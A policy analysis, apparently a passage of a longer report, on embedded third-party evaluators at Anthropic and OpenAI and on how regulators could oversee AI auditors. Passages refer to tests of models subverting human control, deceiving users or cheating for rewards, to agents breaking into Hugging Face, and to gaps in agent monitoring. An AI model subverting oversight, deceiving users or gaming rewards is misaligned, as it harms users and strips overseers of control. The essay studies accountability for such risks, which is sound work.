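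Anthropic says it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. This is reasonable, because a newcomer can misread a test result, and a careless sentence about growing a virus could do real harm. But Anthropic has also said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish once the review is finished. Anthropic will therefore read the review before it decides, which puts pressure on SecureBio to write a favorable one. Anthropic could reduce this pressure by saying in advance what an evaluator must do to earn more access and freedom, such as completing two reviews without a security breach.

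### OpenAI's terms for Apollo, METR and Transluce

OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments on 16 November. They consist of Goodfire's work and separate agreements with Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

Six Apollo researchers will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that demanding tests do not provoke them to try, that they have not tried during internal use, and that any reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and a second on the remaining three. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

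METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. It can set its own priorities within that run and use saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which thezvi quotes, that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but faults that developed in another run may not show up there. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring but haven't settled its scope.

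Transluce will review the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models deceive or manipulate people, or cheat to earn rewards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. The work lasts six weeks from early December, so the team will lose some of its time to the holidays. OpenAI must approve each team member and can object on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks.

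The table compares Apollo's and Transluce's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Material relevant to the agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
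| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to treat METR like colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Narrowly defined categories of information | Confidential information, including evidence, and unconfirmed statements by staff | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
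| What the evaluator can say about it | Can criticise redactions in public | Can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions | Will list refused requests and can say if restrictions affected its conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could keep serious problems from the public. Suppose Transluce finds that an unreleased model deceives its users far more often than a released one. It can publish only the released model's result. If OpenAI then decides not to release the worse model, that may be the right decision, but the public won't learn why, and OpenAI's staff may go on using the model. Activity inside a company can also affect outsiders, as it did when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test inside OpenAI.

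Transluce will give an unredacted version of the report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which is outside OpenAI's management, and can take complaints about access or redactions directly to the committee. This satisfies the letter's condition about reaching the board and gives directors a chance to act on evidence the public can't see, but it doesn't give customers a way to find out whether the directors acted.

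### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo can't publish what employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this "attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

OpenAI has a reasonable case for this, because employees can be wrong, exaggerate or repeat gossip. Attestation also gives Apollo something firmer to publish than an unnamed engineer's opinion.

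However, the rule may discourage employees from speaking. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend in March. Apollo finds no record of it and asks OpenAI to confirm. If only four people knew about the monitor, OpenAI now has a short list of suspects. Apollo could protect her by asking about all the monitor's interruptions that year, but a broader question would make it easier for OpenAI to give a vague answer.

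Apollo can't easily avoid the problem by finding its own sources, either. If an employee outside the approved group approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. OpenAI points out that assessors can ask to speak to more people, but an employee with something awkward to report may not want them to ask for her by name.

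### Whether this is employee-like access

Transluce writes that its access in its pilot is "not comparable" to an employee's. Critics say the same of the whole programme. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale complained that none of the assessing organisations could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff message one another, and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. thezvi added that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

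In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until about the beginning of October, recalls outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope before the announcement. He says he asked his colleagues why they were having these conversations at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and that nobody had a good answer.

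OpenAI defends the November agreements as a first phase. Its spokesperson Gaby Raila said that no standards exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. The assessors will also get access that outsiders rarely have. OpenAI's list, quoted by ITPro, includes source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, as saying that evaluators need such material to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a particular test of resistance to being shut down.

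Whether evaluators should be able to read a firm's Slack messages is less obvious than the critics suggest. The messages may include jokes, salary complaints and customers' secrets, and an evaluator who quotes a bad-tempered one out of context could be very unfair to its author. But an employee investigating an accident would normally be able to read what colleagues wrote on the day it happened. METR suggested a more useful standard than access to any particular program in an October proposal quoted by Mother Jones. It wrote that independent experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

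By that standard, OpenAI's terms don't yet meet Altman's promise. An employee who studied subversion wouldn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague in the next team. Describing the arrangement as a first phase explains the gap, but OpenAI would be more convincing if it gave dates for closing it. The closest it has come is its plan for Transluce to return in early 2027 for about eight weeks with broader access, but Transluce notes that the details aren't final.

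### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Balesni's departure was the subject of a dispute. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed him and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR investigators who studied the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said the company gave him no details and put nothing in writing, and that "talking to METR was my job". He thought the real reason was his repeated warning that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had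 leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking it and called the stated reason a pretext.

OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had confirmed that all three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, and that it had not fired anyone for raising safety concerns. It also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The three had urged the company's safety leadership to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

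Outsiders can't settle the matter from these statements. Employers often have good reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, and an employee who has broken a rule may sincerely believe that the rule was an excuse to dismiss them. Both sides could also be partly right. OpenAI may have found a real breach of its procedures and treated it more severely because the people involved had become a nuisance. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with any specific concerns. A written allegation, even a private one, would give them a specific claim to answer.

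The effect on evaluators doesn't depend entirely on who is right. The remaining staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute involving contact with outsiders, but they may not know exactly what the three did wrong. A cautious engineer will probably say less to Apollo than OpenAI's rules allow. Being on OpenAI's list of approved staff would show her that the company wants her to talk, but it might not reassure her much. Korbak was an official contact, and if his account is accurate, that gave him little protection. OpenAI could help by publishing a rule that spells out what employees may tell an embedded evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

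### Trade secrets and evaluators who also work for rivals

The companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry secrets to their competitors. This is a real concern because METR has teams assigned to both Anthropic and OpenAI. An evaluator could reveal a secret without copying a file. Suppose she learns at one developer that an expensive training method failed. If an engineer at the next developer tells her that his team is about to try it, her look of surprise may save them several months.

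Theft is another risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. But a small nonprofit that holds several AI companies' secrets is an attractive target, and can't easily match those companies' security budgets.

Deciding what to publish is harder when a trade secret is also evidence of danger. For example, a developer might discover a cheaper training method that also makes a model's reasoning unreadable. The method would be worth a great deal to competitors, and the public would have an obvious interest in knowing its effect on the model. Anthropic and OpenAI may soon sell shares at valuations of around a trillion dollars, which increases both the damage a leak could do and their incentive to keep bad news quiet by describing it as intellectual property.

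According to Reuters, one of two precautions that the companies and evaluators have discussed is having the developer's employees observe the evaluators as they work. This would make it harder for evaluators to copy documents, but the developer would learn what they suspected before they had finished investigating, and few people would complain about their manager in front of an observer. The developer could instead have its security staff record which files the evaluators open, keep those records from the team under assessment, and leave interviews private.

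The other precaution is to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This rule is sensible for individuals and easy to follow, because METR could put a firewall between its two teams. Someone senior at METR would still have to read both reports, but one or two people are easier to watch than two whole teams. The rule would do more harm if it applied to organisations. METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and would then need the goodwill of only the company it chose. The public would also lose an evaluator who could notice that one developer had solved a safety problem that the other described as unsolvable.

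### Whether partners publish unwelcome findings

Evaluators who depend on a company's cooperation sometimes publish findings unfavorable to it. METR and Redwood Research contradicted OpenAI's account of why its agents broke into Hugging Face. In March 2026, METR also published new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its agents, and it and Redwood later did the same for OpenAI's. But METR agreed with the conclusions of one of Anthropic's sabotage reports after reading the unredacted version. METR could have been right in each case, so its agreement is not evidence of weakness.

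METR let readers see how its review of another Anthropic report changed. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic discussed the danger of catastrophe if Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automated research and development. METR (2026) published two versions of its review in May. The updated version took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the report, and METR promised a further review if the final text contained other changes that affected its opinion. Both versions came with an appendix on the review process and on how the two differed. Readers can therefore compare METR's first judgement with its later one and check whether anything important was removed.

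METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also exposes a gap in the rules on redaction. METR noted that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions in the report. But Anthropic's argument relied substantially on evidence that it summarised but didn't publish, including internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR did not consider whether leaving this out was appropriate. A company doesn't have to redact a figure it never puts in its report, so an evaluator with the right to challenge redactions may find nothing to challenge, and also needs the right to say what the company should have included.

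Changes to emphasis and tone are harder to trace than deletions. METR and Redwood told readers that they had edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of the Hugging Face report after hearing from OpenAI, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Some of these changes were probably ordinary good editing. But journalists base headlines on what a report emphasizes, so moving an alarming paragraph from the first page to the ninth can have much the same effect as deleting it.

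The published criticisms show that partnership doesn't always silence an evaluator, but most of them concern weaknesses that a company can fix and then take credit for fixing. An evaluator would find it harder to publish, a few weeks before a developer sold shares, that the developer had broken its own safety rules to meet a release date. No evaluator seems to have faced that choice yet.

These examples do not come from the new arrangements either. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but did not present either as the work of its six staff inside Anthropic. Transluce's pilot starts in December. Its report should list what the team asked to see and what OpenAI refused, so readers can check how much of the promised access the team received.

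## Who checks the evaluators

When Transluce publishes its report on OpenAI, readers will have to rely on the two organisations' own account of what Transluce asked for and what OpenAI refused. Outsiders can't check most of the promises in such agreements. If a developer removes an embarrassing figure by calling it a trade secret, for example, they can't tell whether it broke the contract. The two sides can also change the contract later without telling anyone.

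Sometimes neither the evaluator nor the developer wants to enforce their contract. If an evaluator promises 200 tests and runs 50, a developer that likes the result has no reason to complain. The people who rely on the report might object, but they aren't parties to the contract and may never have read it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outsiders rarely see the terms on which developers grant access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the developer controls those terms whether it pays for the evaluation or merely allows it.

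Someone outside the contract therefore has to be able to review the evaluator's work. Financial auditors have had such an overseer for more than 20 years.

### How the United States inspects its auditors

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of Enron. Until then, American accounting firms had mostly reviewed each other. The PCAOB now oversees them.

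- Registration: an accounting firm has to register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The regulator then knows who is doing the work and has something to take away.
- A standard: the PCAOB writes the rules for a proper audit, which the SEC has to approve.
- Inspection: its staff read a selection of each firm's files. They visit firms that audit more than 100 listed companies every year, and smaller ones at least every three years.
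- Penalties: the PCAOB can fine firms and individual accountants, or bar them from auditing listed companies.

Each step depends on the others. A register without a standard lists careful and careless auditors together. If nobody inspects their work against the standard, auditors judge their own compliance, and if inspectors can't punish anyone, they may find the same faults every year.

PCAOB inspectors review only some of a firm's audits, mainly those with a higher risk of error, and concentrate on the parts most likely to go wrong. They read the working papers and question the people who wrote them. For example, an inspector might ask how the auditor knew that a $40 million sale took place before the end of the year. If the only evidence is an email from the sales director, the auditor should have looked further, even if the sale turns out to be genuine.

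The inspectors also examine how the firm trains and supervises its staff. The PCAOB publishes its findings about individual audits without naming the clients. It keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. This gives firms a reason to fix the problems quickly, but a company choosing an auditor during those months won't know about them.

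Inspectors reported that auditors had signed opinions without enough evidence in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and about 39% in 2024. At the four largest American firms, the rate fell from about 26% to 20%. These figures overstate how often ordinary audits fall short, because inspectors choose audits where they expect to find problems. They also don't mean that 39% of the accounts were wrong. GAO's reviews of the defence auditors had the same limit.

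Like an evaluator who samples a laboratory's records, an inspector who samples files is more likely to catch a bad habit than a single lapse. Suppose an evaluator completes 40 evaluations a year and an inspector picks four at random. If the evaluator cut corners in only one, the inspector has a 10% chance of picking it. If the evaluator cut corners in ten, the chance that the inspector picks at least one of them is

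1 − (30 × 29 × 28 × 27) / (40 × 39 × 38 × 37) ≈ 70%

Evaluators of the most capable AI models each produce only a few major reports a year, so an inspector could read all of them.

### Whether inspection improves audits

Changes in deficiency rates can't show whether inspection works, because inspectors may change which audits they choose or how strict they are. The accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux published a better comparison in 2016. Auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States have to register with the PCAOB, but some governments, including China's, refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors who might face an inspection with auditors who followed the same rules but knew that no inspector would come.

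Auditors who could face inspection warned that a client might go out of business, and reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, more often than auditors who could not. Their clients also showed fewer signs of having manipulated their profits. The possibility of inspection gave these auditors a reason to be more careful even before an inspector arrived.

The comparison isn't a randomised experiment. Countries that turn away American inspectors may also have weaker courts or less inquisitive newspapers, either of which could affect audit quality. Auditors who fear inspection may also issue unnecessary warnings to protect themselves. But the result agrees with the Gujarat experiment, in which auditors reported more honestly when someone repeated their measurements.

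The PCAOB has also shown how an overseer can fail. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. In 2019 it paid $50 million to settle charges over this and other conduct. Inspectors, like evaluators, can be tempted by a job at the firm they assess.

Politicians can weaken an overseer too. The SEC appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and given its work to the SEC, but the proposal failed in the Senate. The PCAOB began 2026 with a smaller budget. An AI regulator could be more vulnerable, because it would have fewer established users to defend it.

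### The AEF-1 standard

AI evaluators have made some progress on the second of the PCAOB's four steps, which is having a standard to work to. On its page for the launch event, *AI Evaluator Forum*, Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations. That standard, AEF-1, appeared in 2025, with Conrad Stosz of Transluce as lead author. It sets minimum conditions for an outside evaluation.

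Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, summarise the conditions. They cover four things.

- Access: evaluators can at least put open-ended questions to the model, and ideally examine its inner workings.
- Resources: they have enough time for a thorough assessment, and enough computing power to follow up surprising results with new tests.
- Analytic autonomy: they decide on the scope and methods and on how to present the results.
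- Transparency: they disclose their methods.

Many of OpenAI's arrangements would be hard to reconcile with the third condition, because the company has a say in both the scope of the evaluation and the published results. An evaluator that applied AEF-1 strictly would have to decline such work or tell readers which condition it did not meet. Disclosure is often the better choice, because an evaluator that declines the work learns nothing.

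AEF-1 applies to a single evaluation. Adan and colleagues object that this overlooks whether an evaluator can keep working on its own terms. An evaluator that relies on free computing credits from a developer might meet every AEF-1 condition, publish an unwelcome report and then run out of credits. Adan and colleagues treat such credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, and philanthropic grants as under its control for as long as the money lasts.

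Adoption of AEF-1 is also voluntary. Evaluators wrote the standard, as accountants once wrote their own rules, and without inspectors readers have only an evaluator's word that it complied. Government institutes are working on the more technical side. In July 2026 an international network of them, now known as NAAIMES, published guidance on automated testing, in which it called third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI (NAAIMES, 2026). A regulator could combine such technical guidance with AEF-1, but it would still have to decide how much time is "sufficient" before it could punish anyone for allowing too little.

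### Four levels of assurance

Readers also need to know how much an audit could have found. An evaluator who ran tests for five days and one who read company records for a year might both write "we found no serious problems". Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish such reports. They define an audit to include checking a company's safety claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and good practice elsewhere, as well as testing models.

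| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely information from the company | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties | The best of current practice |
| 2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | Something about risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Still fewer untested assumptions | Broader conclusions about systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
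| 4 | Evidence strong enough to expose a company that is trying to deceive | That the company has not misled the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

A developer might claim that it monitors all of its internal AI agents. At the first level, an auditor might test the monitor on examples and report how many it catches. At the second, she might also read the logs and ask engineers whether anyone switched the monitor off. The logs could still be incomplete, so at the higher levels she would need evidence that nobody had altered them and that no agents were running on computers she didn't know about. To get that evidence, she would need far more access than a desk and a company laptop provide.

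METR's work inside Anthropic seems to have some features of the second level, because METR can see how the company manages its risks. But no embedded evaluator can yet rule out deception by its host. A clean report from METR would mean that METR found nothing seriously wrong in what it saw and that Anthropic had probably not hidden anything, though the second conclusion depends on trust in Anthropic.

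Audits also go out of date. If a developer updates a model in June, it shouldn't keep advertising the clean report from May. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically if any assumption stops being true. Kalkar and colleagues similarly want a verifier's findings to cover only the version and use that it examined.

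### Conflicts of interest when experts are few

A strict ban on past ties to developers would leave hardly any AI auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure and limits instead. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for developers to shop for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods would apply to moves between developers and auditors in either direction. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

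An organisation that lacks some expertise could hire subcontractors or join a consortium, which could considerably widen the choice of evaluators. For example, an accounting firm could check a developer's records and internal controls while university biologists tested the model. Because this would also spread responsibility, somebody in the consortium would need to sign for the whole report.

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They hope it could change its rules as fast as the technology changes, which government agencies seldom do.

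Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be among the first organisations to face inspection. They may know best what inspectors should look for, but they also have an interest in rules that their own organisations can easily meet. (The paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.)

An inspector of AI evaluations would need somewhat different files from an inspector of accounts: the evaluator's plan, the outputs of each test, earlier drafts, and the requests that the developer refused. Rerunning the tests isn't enough because, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, the same input can produce different outputs, depending on the model's version and settings or on chance. If the inspector's result differed from the evaluator's, she would have to see the original outputs before she could conclude that the evaluator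 had made its result up.

### Illinois requires an audit but doesn't inspect the auditor

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. In July, DLA Piper (2026) described it as the only American AI law with such a requirement. The rule covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

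The auditor has to establish whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's section on safety frameworks, the documents in which developers describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law requires developers to follow their frameworks, so the audit would fill a gap that thezvi noticed in OpenAI's four assessments, none of which checks whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. But a developer with a vague framework will find it easier to pass than one with a demanding framework.

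Under the law, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, so Anthropic could not hire Goodfire while it owned shares in Goodfire. It is less clear whether Accenture's business helping clients use Claude would count.

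The audit provisions contain nothing about auditors who advised on the work they are auditing. They also don't require auditors to be licensed or inspected. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that a state senator complained during the debate that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators then added detail about who could do audits, and the final text requires "demonstrated competence" and experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of powerful AI models. That probably addresses the senator's complaint, but no official has to approve the auditor before the work starts.

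The state will also see less than a PCAOB inspector would. Auditors must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. The developer then publishes a redacted report within 30 days and sends the same version to the state. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report. The law exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to have them sometimes.

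Developers can also stop auditors from copying or keeping documents, and can restrict their note-taking. This protects secrets, but it could leave almost nothing on file for an inspector to review. A developer could solve the problem by keeping a sealed copy of the auditor's evidence that only the regulator could open. Illinois already requires developers to keep the unredacted report for as long as they deploy a frontier model and for five years afterward, but the rule doesn't cover the auditor's notes.

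Only the Attorney General can seek penalties against developers that break the law, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Such fines are small for a company with revenues in the tens of billions. The auditor has to sign the report, which puts its reputation at risk, but the audit provisions don't set a penalty for a careless auditor.

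### California will register auditors that nobody has to hire

California chose the opposite order. In September 2026 it enacted two laws about AI auditors, but it doesn't require developers to hire one.

The first law creates a public register. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors have to submit a description of their methods but don't have to pass an examination. The state will announce prominently that registration isn't an endorsement.

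The law defines independence more broadly than Illinois's does. A registered auditor can't take on a client if it has a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It also can't audit anything that it "materially designed, developed, implemented, or operated" for the client. Under this rule, Goodfire couldn't audit a safety system that it had largely built for OpenAI. Members of the audit team can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and in the previous 12 months they can't have had a responsible role there in the matter being audited.

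An earlier version of the bill would also have barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit. The legislature removed that rule, so an auditor can now apply for a job at a company days after signing a favourable report on it.

The state won't routinely inspect auditors' files. It may investigate when somebody reports misconduct, and can then remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to fix the problem. Auditors have to keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report them, so a complaint could lead to action. But someone has to know about the fault and want it exposed. In the worst case, where the auditor is lenient and the client is grateful, there may be no such person. Auditors who are also licensed accountants can mostly follow their profession's rules instead, and the state accountancy board investigates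 them.

The second law concerns independent verification organisations, auditors whom the state designates as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, a state agency has to decide what these auditors must show to qualify and when they can lose the designation, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The agency has to consider whether an auditor depends on the company it assesses for its operations or management, and whether the company could control its conclusions. Auditors may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. Every year they must report changes in their funding and policies.

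The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, describes the scheme as voluntary. Earlier drafts gave developers a strong reason to take part. One would have protected a developer from claims for injury or damage if an approved organisation had certified its model, and a later one would have made courts presume that such a developer had taken reasonable care. Either rule would also have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case, so developers have less reason to seek an audit or to look for a lenient auditor.

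Most embedded evaluation will probably fall outside both laws. METR wants to know whether Anthropic's models are dangerous, which is different from checking the controls that California law requires. A team could therefore work inside a developer for years without having to register.

### Europe and the White House

In the European Union, a developer can sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception is realistic while experts are scarce, but a developer could also qualify for it by offering terms that evaluators are unlikely to accept.

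The code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and whose conclusions the developer doesn't control. California's wording is similar but expressly allows the assessed company to pay. The code doesn't set up a body like the PCAOB to read the evaluators' files.

The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker still. It is voluntary, and so vague that a signatory could reasonably claim almost any outside review satisfies it.

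| Rule | Must developers use an outside auditor? | Independence | Inspection of auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | No financial interest in each other, no payment by result | None in the audit provisions |
| California AB 1405 | No | No compromising ties, no auditing one's own work | After a complaint |
| California SB 813 | No | No operational or management dependence, no payment by result | Annual reports by the organisation, which can lose its title |
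| EU code of practice | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | No financial, operational or management dependence | None |
| White House accord | A voluntary promise | Not defined | None |

Illinois and California's laws would make a fairly good system if combined, but inspectors would still visit only after something had gone wrong. Kalkar and colleagues' survey in November listed two federal proposals that would go further, neither of which had become law. Under a discussion draft from June, a federal centre would license verifiers of frontier models. A bill introduced in July would require large developers to be assessed every six months by an organisation licensed through the Department of Commerce.

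### Whether licensing would protect the evaluators who already have access

A licence can also keep good evaluators out. Suppose it costs $200,000 a year to write the required procedures, secure the computers and answer the regulator's questions. An evaluator with a budget of $20 million would spend 1% of it on compliance, while a newcomer with $1 million would spend 20%. If the regulator also requires experience with unreleased models, only organisations that developers have already given access to such models can qualify, so developers would determine which evaluators could be licensed.

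Some governments limit the number of evaluators. Connecticut's pilot scheme, also in Kalkar and colleagues' survey, allows the state to select up to five verification organisations. The state might hesitate to punish one, because suspending it would remove at least a fifth of the supply. California's agency must also consult working groups that include engineers from AI companies, who may honestly believe that the best evaluators are the ones they already work with.

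Adan and colleagues offer evidence that formal participation in testing does not always shift power over it. They studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by an international network of government institutes. The institutes that led each joint test also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, progressed from labelling data to designing tasks, but the researchers found no record that it had run a model. In the African projects, evaluators who designed a test without controlling the computers or funding behind it were at most partly independent, and a licence would not have given them control of either.

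In Citizen Portal's account of a hearing on California's register, the California Chamber of Commerce thought the register premature because there were no clear standards for judging auditors. It warned that the register would lead to audits of questionable quality. Waiting for mature standards leaves evaluators unsupervised, but acting now may reward whoever wrote the first draft of those standards.

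Supporters of licensing can reply that the field is already concentrated. Developers admit a handful of evaluators without having to explain their choices, and a rejected evaluator can't appeal. Published criteria would at least let it find out what it lacked. Brundage and colleagues propose tiered certificates with endorsements for specialities, which would let a small group qualify to test biological risks without proving that it could audit an entire company. Public money for computing and security would help newcomers more than a simpler application form.

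A regulator could also leave some work unlicensed. People who test released products from outside don't need access to secrets, and they can embarrass a licensed evaluator that missed something obvious. California's register probably won't affect most of them, because it covers only audits tied to compliance with state law.

Inspection raises fewer of these problems than licensing does, since a regulator can read evaluators' files without limiting the number of evaluators. Inspection could start with a rule that anyone who publishes an assessment based on a developer's confidential information must keep the evidence and show it to an inspector on request. The inspectors would need the same scarce expertise as the evaluators, and some would have worked with them. But a former bank examiner could still check whether the evaluator ran the tests it described, and whether it dropped a finding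 from its report after a call from the developer.
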